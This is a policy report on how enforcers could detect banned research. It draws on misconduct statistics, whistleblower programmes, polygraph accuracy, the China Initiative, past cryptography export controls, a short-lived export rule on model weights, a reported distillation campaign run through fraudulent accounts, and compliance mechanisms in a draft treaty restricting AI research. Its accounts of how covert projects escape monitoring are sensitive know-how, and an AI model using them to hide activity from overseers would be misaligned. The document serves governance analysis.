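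Official findings of misconduct are far rarer than admissions, whichever of these figures is used. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the public health agencies. It normally publishes about ten findings a year, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). The article linked the low number that year to questions about staff cuts and leadership turnover at the office. In 2024, ORI received 713 allegations and made six findings (Martin and Merrill, 2026).

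The number of published findings understates how much misconduct the system detects. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the office closed 82 cases in which a university or other institution had found misconduct but the office decided not to make a finding of its own. The office published only two findings that year, although it or an institution had concluded in 84 cases that a researcher had broken the rules.

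A rough calculation shows how uncertain the detection probability remains even in a field with this much data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most of the research concerned, says it supports more than 300,000 researchers. The calculation assumes that each violator cheats once, that the older surveys cover an average career of 20 years, and that American researchers behave like those in the surveys.

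| Survey | Share admitting fraud | Violators per year among 300,000 | Share ending in a published finding, at ten a year | Share ending in an institution's finding, at 84 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli | 2.0% in a career | about 300 | 3.4% | 28% |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | 8.3% in three years | about 8,300 | 0.1% | 1% |

The two surveys give detection probabilities that differ by a factor of 28, and the definition of detection adds another factor of eight. Still, a published finding of fraud is unlikely by either estimate. Fraud should also be easier to catch than restricted research that nobody publishes, because the fraudster has to publish the false result.

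Inspections seem to find more misconduct than waiting for complaints does. According to Fanelli, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely audited clinical studies between 1977 and 1990 and judged 2% of the investigators guilty of serious misconduct. Counts of cases confirmed by the US government put the rate at no more than one scientist in 10,000. The auditors could compare a study with its underlying records, which readers of the published paper don't see.

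The Dutch survey also asked respondents how likely they thought others were to notice bad practice. Those who rated detection by reviewers one standard deviation higher had about 40% lower odds of fabrication or falsification. This fits the point that deterrence depends on people's own estimate of the risk. But the survey took place at a single time, so the explanation may instead be that honest researchers trust reviewers more. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found no such link for detection by collaborators, who are best placed to see what happens in the laboratory.

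### Colleagues who report

A collaborator who notices a violation may not report it. Fanelli found five surveys that asked scientists what they had done about misconduct they had seen, and in about half the cases someone had taken some action. In the largest survey, a 2005 study of more than 2,000 researchers with NIH funding, respondents had themselves reported 24% of the suspected cases, and someone else had reported another 33%. As far as the respondents knew, the remaining 43% or so went unreported.

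A 24% chance that a witness reports is far higher than Grimes's lowest leak rate of about four in a million per year, partly because the two numbers measure different things. His rate spreads a few leaks over everyone who might have known, while the survey covers only people who had noticed a violation. Also, a scientist who suspects a colleague of fraud usually isn't part of it and can report it within their own institution without risking prison, while few people in a secret weapons institute have either advantage. Rewards and legal protection can partly make up for this.

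The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs the best-known programme for paying whistleblowers. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected, paid from a fund that violators finance (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the total paid since 2010 at over $2 billion and proposes the programme as a model for exposing secret AI projects.

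Annual totals vary widely, so a potential whistleblower can't know in advance whether a year's total will be high or low. Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that the commission awarded about $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year and $255 million in 2024. It awarded $60 million in 2025. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that 65 people shared more than $158 million in the year that ended in September 2026.

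Offering money also attracts worthless tips. The commission received about 27,000 tips in 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Even without those, there were more than 300 tips for every person who received an award that year, although awards come years after the tips that earned them. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports about 26,000 tips in 2026 and a 24% fall in enforcement actions, to 348. Whistleblowers' lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, that AI was causing a surge of tips. The annual totals have not risen overall, but tips that software can write in minutes would make it harder to find the useful ones.

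### Whether rewards work

Studies of financial fraud mostly suggest that rewards help expose it. In a 2010 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, whistleblowers can by law receive a share of the money the government recovers when it has been defrauded. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. The gap is large and in the expected direction, though other differences between health care and other industries may contribute to it.

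To study deterrence, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the SEC's programme newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies that some state laws already exposed to it. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by roughly 12 to 22%, which still leaves most of the fraud in place. The estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies were committing fraud, because economists cannot observe undetected cases. The evidence is weaker than advocates sometimes claim. For example, Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that it is "fully documented" that larger awards significantly deter wrongdoing.

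A reward for exposing forbidden research would have to be a fixed sum from public funds, like the American offer for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The commission pays whistleblowers a share of what it collects, and its 2025 report describes one who saved investigators a lot of work but received nothing, because the investigators had recovered no money by the time of the final order. A foreign government's secret laboratory will not pay a fine, and a small group of programmers may have no money to collect.

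Penalising whistleblowers for their own part in a violation could be a bigger mistake in research than in finance. In 2025 the commission reduced four awards because the recipients had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because they had waited too long to report it. Those reductions seem fair when many innocent accountants might have reported the misconduct instead. But in a secret project of ten people, everyone who knows the work's purpose may be a participant, and they become more culpable the longer they wait. To encourage them to report, a programme would need to offer immunity as well as money, and perhaps relocation. Scher suggests asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family, which would have addressed one of the fears that kept Soviet scientists silent.

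Money may also matter less to AI researchers. The average award in 2025 was about $1.25 million, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can hold shares worth far more.

### Whistleblower law for AI

In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back equity departing employees had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement. The following month, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was not yet regulated. A ban on some kinds of AI research would partly solve this problem by making the conduct illegal.

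California went furthest of the American states with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The act bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, but the act offers no reward for reporting. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who comes across a hidden training run may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

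At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors across the industry who report legal violations or serious security vulnerabilities, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive those rights. It too offers whistleblowers protection but no payment. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports.

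Only the proposals on chips follow the SEC's example closely. CNAS recommended a programme to reward people who report smugglers. As introduced in April 2025, a Senate bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. This approach suits smuggling because the companies involved handle large sums that the government can seize, and because shipping clerks and accountants may learn about the violation without having planned it.

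These laws all work best inside companies that obey courts. An employee in California can sue over a dismissal, but someone in a secret state programme abroad would have to get out of the country before such a right could help them.

### Lie detectors and false alarms

If insiders don't come forward, an enforcer can question them. Scher lists polygraph tests among the ways of finding covert AI projects. He acknowledges that scientists haven't shown the tests to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

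A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a review of polygraph research. The Department of Energy had asked for the review after a spying scare at its nuclear weapons laboratories, where Congress had required polygraph screening.

The reviewers summarised accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The studies they examined typically gave values of 0.85 to 0.9. Most of these studies were of mediocre quality, and they concerned specific incidents, such as a staged theft, that an examiner can ask precise questions about. The reviewers expected accuracy to be lower in screening, where the examiner has no specific incident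 to ask about and must ask vaguer questions.

Their best-known example favors the test. It assumes an accuracy of 0.9 and a workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. The examiner can choose how suspicious a score has to be for someone to fail.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch 80% of spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
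| Lenient enough to spare most innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

Neither setting is much use, because the first leaves the agency with 1,606 suspects and two undetected spies, and the second lets eight spies pass. The reviewers concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, for example, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

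Suppose now that somebody invents a much better test, and that an enforcer uses it on AI researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to developing the most advanced systems. Take 20,000 of them, with 20 violators among them, and a test that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

20 × 0.80 = 16 violators

19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200 innocent researchers

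Someone who fails has a 7% chance of being a violator. If the false-alarm rate were about 16%, as in the strict setting of the 2003 example, nearly 3,200 innocent researchers would fail.

Whether 216 names count as a success depends on what the enforcer does with them. It has narrowed 20,000 people to about 1% of that number and kept most of the violators on the list, which supports Scher's view of weak signals. If it then quietly checks public records, the 200 innocent people may never notice. If it suspends clearances or sends the police, it harms more than twelve innocent researchers for each violator it finds. Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. A second independent test at the same rates would leave about 13 violators and two innocent people, but someone who fails because of anxiety is likely to fail again.

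The reviewers accepted that polygraphs may be useful even without being accurate. People who believe the machine works may confess, or may not apply for a sensitive job if they have something to hide. Each publicised failure weakens that belief. Polygraphs can also deter honest scientists, who have a good reason to work elsewhere if they learn the false-alarm rate.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how suspicion can affect lawful research. The department launched it in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft on behalf of the Chinese government. Prosecutors also used it to charge academics, mostly over undisclosed Chinese funding or appointments rather than theft of secrets.

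The government had reasons for concern. The department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. In 2022 a court sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom agents had lured to Belgium, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal jet-engine technology. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Officials also argued that if applicants conceal foreign money, agencies can't judge conflicts of interest or tell whether they are paying for the same work twice.

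The percentages show how often China featured in cases that prosecutors brought. Someone deciding whom to investigate needs to know how often scientists with Chinese connections had done anything wrong, which the percentages don't measure. Investigators who look mainly at China will also find mainly cases involving China.

In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of the 77 cases it could trace to the initiative. About a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage. Nearly 90% of the 148 individual defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted or had pleaded guilty. The low conviction rate partly reflects defendants who were in China and could not be tried, but several academic cases failed on their merits. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest.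 In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas.

Anming Hu worked at the University of Tennessee, the same university as John Reece Roth. FBI agents suspected Hu of spying and covertly watched him and his son for nearly two years without finding any espionage. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university while he worked on research for NASA. At his trial, an agent admitted using false information to put him on the no-fly list. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. The university had dismissed him by then but later gave him his job back.

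Many more researchers came under suspicion but never went to court. NIH asked universities about grant holders with possible undisclosed foreign ties, some of which it could find by comparing grant applications with the affiliations and funders listed in published papers. Science magazine reported in 2023 that these inquiries had covered 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. This indirect monitoring costs little and needs no agents. But it mainly detects incomplete paperwork, and scientists who list a Chinese affiliation on a published paper are not keeping it secret.

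### What scientists said and did

The main evidence on the wider effects comes from a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues. They surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them.

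The last figure is the most troubling for an enforcer. Much American supervision of research depends on conditions attached to federal money, so a scientist who gives up grants is no longer subject to much of it. A campaign to enforce disclosure could therefore reduce what the government can see, even if every scientist it frightened was honest.

The survey has clear limits. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation that campaigned against the initiative, helped to distribute it, and people who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for all scientists of Chinese descent. The researchers did not ask scientists of other backgrounds the same questions. Lieber's trial and the end of the initiative both happened during the survey period. Anti-Asian violence during the pandemic may account for some of the fear, as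 many respondents mentioned it. Many of those who had thought about leaving may never do so.

The same research group used the affiliations listed on published papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who moved from American to Chinese institutions. It found more than 1,400 in 2021, about a fifth more than the year before. This increase is consistent with the survey, but its cause is uncertain, because China was offering scientists generous funding over the same period and pandemic travel rules disrupted careers in both countries.

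In a 2024 paper, Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before the NIH investigations began and those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Both groups lived through the pandemic and depended on foreign partners. After 2018 the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when weighted by citations, and the fall was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on work with China. Travel between the United States and China was unusually difficult during part of this time, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, this is the best evidence that the investigations slowed lawful research, and most of the scientists in the study had never been investigated.

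The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, had reviewed the cases and found no sign that bias had driven them. But he concluded that grouping them under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. He also raised the standard for prosecuting academics over disclosure. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restart the programme under a new name, but it did not become law. The bill's supporters pointed to continuing Chinese espionage, which the department had kept prosecuting after the initiative ended.

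## Past attempts to restrict software research

Cryptography, the study of codes, was the first kind of software research that the American government tried hard to restrict, and few of the researchers were hiding. Until the 1970s the NSA, the government's codebreaking agency, did almost all the advanced work. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal NSA history that the agency later declassified.

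### Secrecy orders and a letter from a home address

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that the speakers and the institute could face prosecution under the arms-export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for Science soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own, although Johnson shows that others in the agency had been considering the same legal argument. The symposium went ahead, and the government did nothing. Some graduate students had their professors present their papers, so that the universities would have to defend them.

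Patent law gave the NSA a stronger tool. An inventor who applies for an American patent has to describe the invention to the government, which can order him to keep it secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later he received a letter warning that he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the letter gave no reason for the order, no end date and no way to appeal. Engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

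The NSA's own experts had advised against the scrambler order. One of them, Howard Rosenblum, wrote that so much of the technology was public that it was "too late to try to close the door", according to an NSA article excerpted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). But the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security", according to another excerpt, in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

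The inventors had trouble finding out who wanted the secrecy. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the Patent Office named the Army, whose reviewer had opposed the order. The inventors then took their story to *Science*, which printed it in September 1978. Neither order lasted more than a few months. The government withdrew Davida's in June, after protests, and lifted the scrambler order in October.

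### Voluntary review

Inman next had his lawyers draft a bill for a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Johnson found no sign that anyone in power seriously considered it. Secure Messaging Apps, a website about encrypted messaging, quotes a 1978 opinion in which government lawyers called the existing arms-export rules unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get approval before publishing cryptographic ideas.

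Inman turned to persuasion, and after talks with universities, the NSA began inviting researchers to send it their papers when submitting them to journals. It could ask for changes, but researchers didn't have to take part or make the changes. By 1982 it had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the system was still running in the 1990s, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research.

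Wallerstein thought the scheme depended on unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject well enough to judge a paper quickly. Some machine learning conferences now accept thousands of papers a year each, so a similar review would need a large number of experts.

Even in cryptography, the scheme could not have stopped someone determined to publish. The NSA's main worry was that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. MIT, for example, sent its cryptography papers to the agency and to other experts for comment at the same time, so the agency would not have seen them first.

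Controlling funding was another possible way to restrict research. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all of the National Science Foundation's funding for unclassified cryptography, which would have let it screen every proposal for material that should be kept secret. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the work. A funding rule would not have applied to companies or to hobbyists, one of whom caused the next major dispute.

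### PGP and Snuffle

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Copies soon appeared abroad, and in 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They could identify him without an informant because he had put his name on the program. In January 1996, when people in many countries were already using PGP, prosecutors closed the case without charging him or giving a reason.

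The spread of copies changes what an enforcer has to achieve. If inspectors recover 99% of a stolen stock of uranium, the thief probably has too little left for a bomb. If they delete 99% of the copies of a program, anyone who holds one of the others can replace them all. Suppose that an enforcer finds and deletes each copy with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance of eliminating all of them is

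0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

with 100 copies and

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

with 1,000. Foreign programmers could also write their own software. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, was even easier to find than Zimmermann because he contacted the government himself. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, in June 1992 he sent the State Department his encryption program, Snuffle, and papers explaining it, to ask whether he needed a licence to publish. Officials said he did, because the program was a munition, and he sued.

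In 1996, a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, the version of the program that people write and read, as speech. She held that the licensing rules were a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 she ruled against the Commerce rules too. But her order to stop enforcing them did not take effect while the government appealed, as Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* explains.

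In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with her. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. That September the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the order by Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the earlier opinion, so it no longer stood as precedent. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

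### Named authors and secret work

In all of these cases, the government knew who was involved. Davida and the Seattle engineers had applied for patents, the symposium speakers were on a printed programme, and Bernstein had written to the regulator. In terms of the earlier models, the detection probability was close to 1. Enforcement failed because the penalty was not credible and deleting every copy was impossible. These cases show that published software is hard to suppress, but they are poor evidence about whether an enforcer could find software research that people keep private.

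A better example of secret work is the British discovery of public-key cryptography. James Ellis, a mathematician at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the basic idea by 1970, and two colleagues had found practical methods by 1974. The agency did not make this public until 1997. GCHQ was breaking no rule, so no enforcer was looking for the work, and a few people outside Britain knew about it. Still, Diffie and Hellman reinvented the idea and became famous for it without learning that it already existed. The research needed only a few gifted people with pencil and paper, so it would have left very little for satellites or customs inspections to detect.

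### Tools for breaking into computers

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, added a control related to "intrusion software", which governments and criminals use to break into computers. The members were mainly concerned about companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments. They restricted the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

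The United States proposed its version in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. To find a weakness before criminals do, a researcher often has to write a working attack and share it with the manufacturer. Many feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office, which could count as a "deemed export". Google estimated that it would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal difficulties.

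The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical, and did not put the proposal into effect. In 2017 the arrangement's members agreed on exemptions for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States introduced a narrower rule in 2022. The researchers had a good case, because the attack code that a company tests on its own network may be identical to the code that a spy uses on someone else's.

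Outsiders exposed some of the companies that had prompted the control. In March 2013 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported finding servers for FinFisher, a commercial spying program, in 25 countries. The servers had to be connected to the internet to receive data from infected computers, so researchers elsewhere could detect them. In 2015 an intruder published the internal files of another seller, the Italian company Hacking Team, including the names of its government customers. Neither exposure required anyone to recognise the software while programmers were still writing it.

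### A control on model weights

In January 2025 the US government tried to control AI models directly, through a Commerce Department rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. A model's *weights* are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and they make up most of the trained model. The rule covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but not weights that a developer had already published.

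Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, mainly because it considered the rule as a whole burdensome and damaging to relations with other countries. The rule therefore provides no evidence of how well an enforcer could police exports of weights.

The physical problem is clear enough, though. Training a model of that size takes thousands of chips, but copying it takes one storage device. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. Over a connection that carries ten gigabits per second, the transfer would take

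8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A company that watches its own network has a fair chance of noticing a terabyte going out. It has much less chance of noticing an algorithm, which an employee can describe in a few pages or simply remember.

### Traces on other people's machines

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows that an employer can see much of what an employee does but may not look until much later. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was negotiating with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

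According to the indictment, Google noticed a separate upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month, and Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google searched the history of his network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

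Google's records were good evidence for a court, but Google discovered the uploads only about 19 months after they began. The records existed only because Ding had worked on his employer's network. If he had developed the same technology at home from his own ideas, Google would have had no records to search.

A company can also watch the customers who use its servers. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models on a large scale. The method, called *distillation*, is to train one model on the answers of another. It is dual-use, because AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic said that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of

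16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670

exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts and comparing notes with other companies. In one case it detected the copying before the rival had released the model it was training.

The accusation comes from a competitor, and outsiders can't examine the server records behind it. If it is accurate, Anthropic could see the questions and answers but not the training that followed, which happened on other companies' machines.

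These cases suggest that outsiders can generally observe software work when the author publishes it, when it uses someone else's server, or when it passes through an employer's network. They can observe hardly any of the work done on a private machine unless they already know whose machine to break into. Large AI projects are a partial exception because they usually need the computing power of a data centre.

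### What American law would allow

An enforcer who finds a violation also needs a law that courts will uphold. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might respond if the government required companies to get approval before releasing a model, or classified AI research as secret.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people use to train and run AI models. Engineers write these algorithms as text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle. A court might give less protection to a company's private algorithms than to academic work. They think model weights probably don't have this protection, because people don't discuss a trillion numbers individually. The weights are instructions to a machine, so they compare them with *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs.

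Part of this argument is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They write that the appeals court in Bernstein's case denied protection to object code, but the panel expressly left that question open because Snuffle did not involve object code. A critic could also object that a language model's function is to produce expression, which makes it hard to separate the working parts from the expressive ones. Mark and Scher acknowledge this objection, and also that the Supreme Court has not ruled on software as speech.

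A ban on running a dangerous experiment regulates conduct, as the laws on growing dangerous germs do, but a ban on publishing the results regulates speech and, on Mark and Scher's analysis, would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision that let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. This is a problem for enforcers because publication is the easiest part of software research to see, and private experiments, though easier to forbid, are much harder to detect.

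Mark and Scher consider a licence for releasing models easier to defend. Courts have accepted licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Promptness could be a problem, since Mark and Scher say an agency might need up to 208 days to get clearance for a new set of questions to AI companies, though the steps they list add up to 268. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because no agency has clear authority to classify AI research or restrict the release of models.

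### The argument from nuclear secrets

The best argument that the United States could lawfully restrict AI research is that it has restricted nuclear research since 1946. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private scientist who has never worked for the government or received its funding. No court has struck down the rule.

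The only court to face the question directly sided with the government. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that people killed in a nuclear war could not benefit from a right to free speech.

Later decisions also help the government. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful legal training to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher also cite several cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of what it did rather than what it expressed. In one, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charges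 stand.

These cases suggest that a narrow law might survive a court challenge, such as one covering detailed instructions for a system shown to be capable of causing mass deaths. A law that classified whole areas of machine learning would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that the government lacked evidence of AI's destructiveness comparable to what it knew about the bomb, but a court would consider whatever evidence existed when it heard the case. Prosecutors would also have to prove in open court that a leak was harmful, which can reveal more of the secret.

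The Progressive case is also a weak precedent. The judge issued only a preliminary order, which does not bind other courts. It lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case that September after a Madison newspaper printed similar information. The disclosure did not give anyone a hydrogen bomb, because building one also requires fissile material. If someone published a dangerous AI method, the main remaining obstacle to using it would be access to enough chips.

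## How visible AI research would be to an enforcer

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would restrict both AI chips and AI research. The institute's researchers think that *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop its development, perhaps for decades. They admit that governments do not currently want such a treaty. Many experts put the chance of extinction closer to 10%. But any ban on AI research would raise the same enforcement problems, whatever the reason for it, and the draft discusses them in some detail.

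### What the draft treaty would ban

Under the draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would reach the lower limit in

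10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds

or about a week, and the upper limit in about two years. Real training runs well below full speed and takes longer. A group with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could therefore run plenty of experiments but could hardly train a large model.

These limits would weaken as methods improved, which is why the draft bans research too. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents to train now would need only

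10,000 / 3⁶ ≈ 14

in six years, few enough to escape monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. By the estimate they cite, the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven on its own. They also worry that somebody will find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less computing.

The draft's Article VIII covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which only to supervise, and could revise those decisions as the field changed. The institute's researchers acknowledge they don't yet have a precise definition. Writing one may be hard, because a better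 way of training a model to read X-rays might also work for a general-purpose model.

Article IX covers compliance checks. Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and receive reports from people who made a forbidden discovery by accident. International officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. The researchers would know about most of this. Article X covers covert monitoring and relies heavily on each government's own intelligence services. Governments would promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

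Article X also provides for challenge inspections, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in any one country. But a council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, unless another rule prevented it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no such veto, but none has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection.

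### Twenty-eight ways to check

In June 2026 Scher, who co-wrote the draft, published a fuller study of how to check compliance with a research ban. He considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own data centres and excellent security, and outsiders might not know it exists. An established AI company might break the rules, though inspectors would already know about the company and such companies generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue for ideological reasons, but Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find a fundamentally new approach.

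His catalogue contains 28 mechanisms in four groups. He ranked each group informally by weighing benefits against drawbacks such as loss of privacy and difficulty of implementation.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted review of their code | Secure workplaces that make evasion harder |
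| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Allowing chips to run only approved models |
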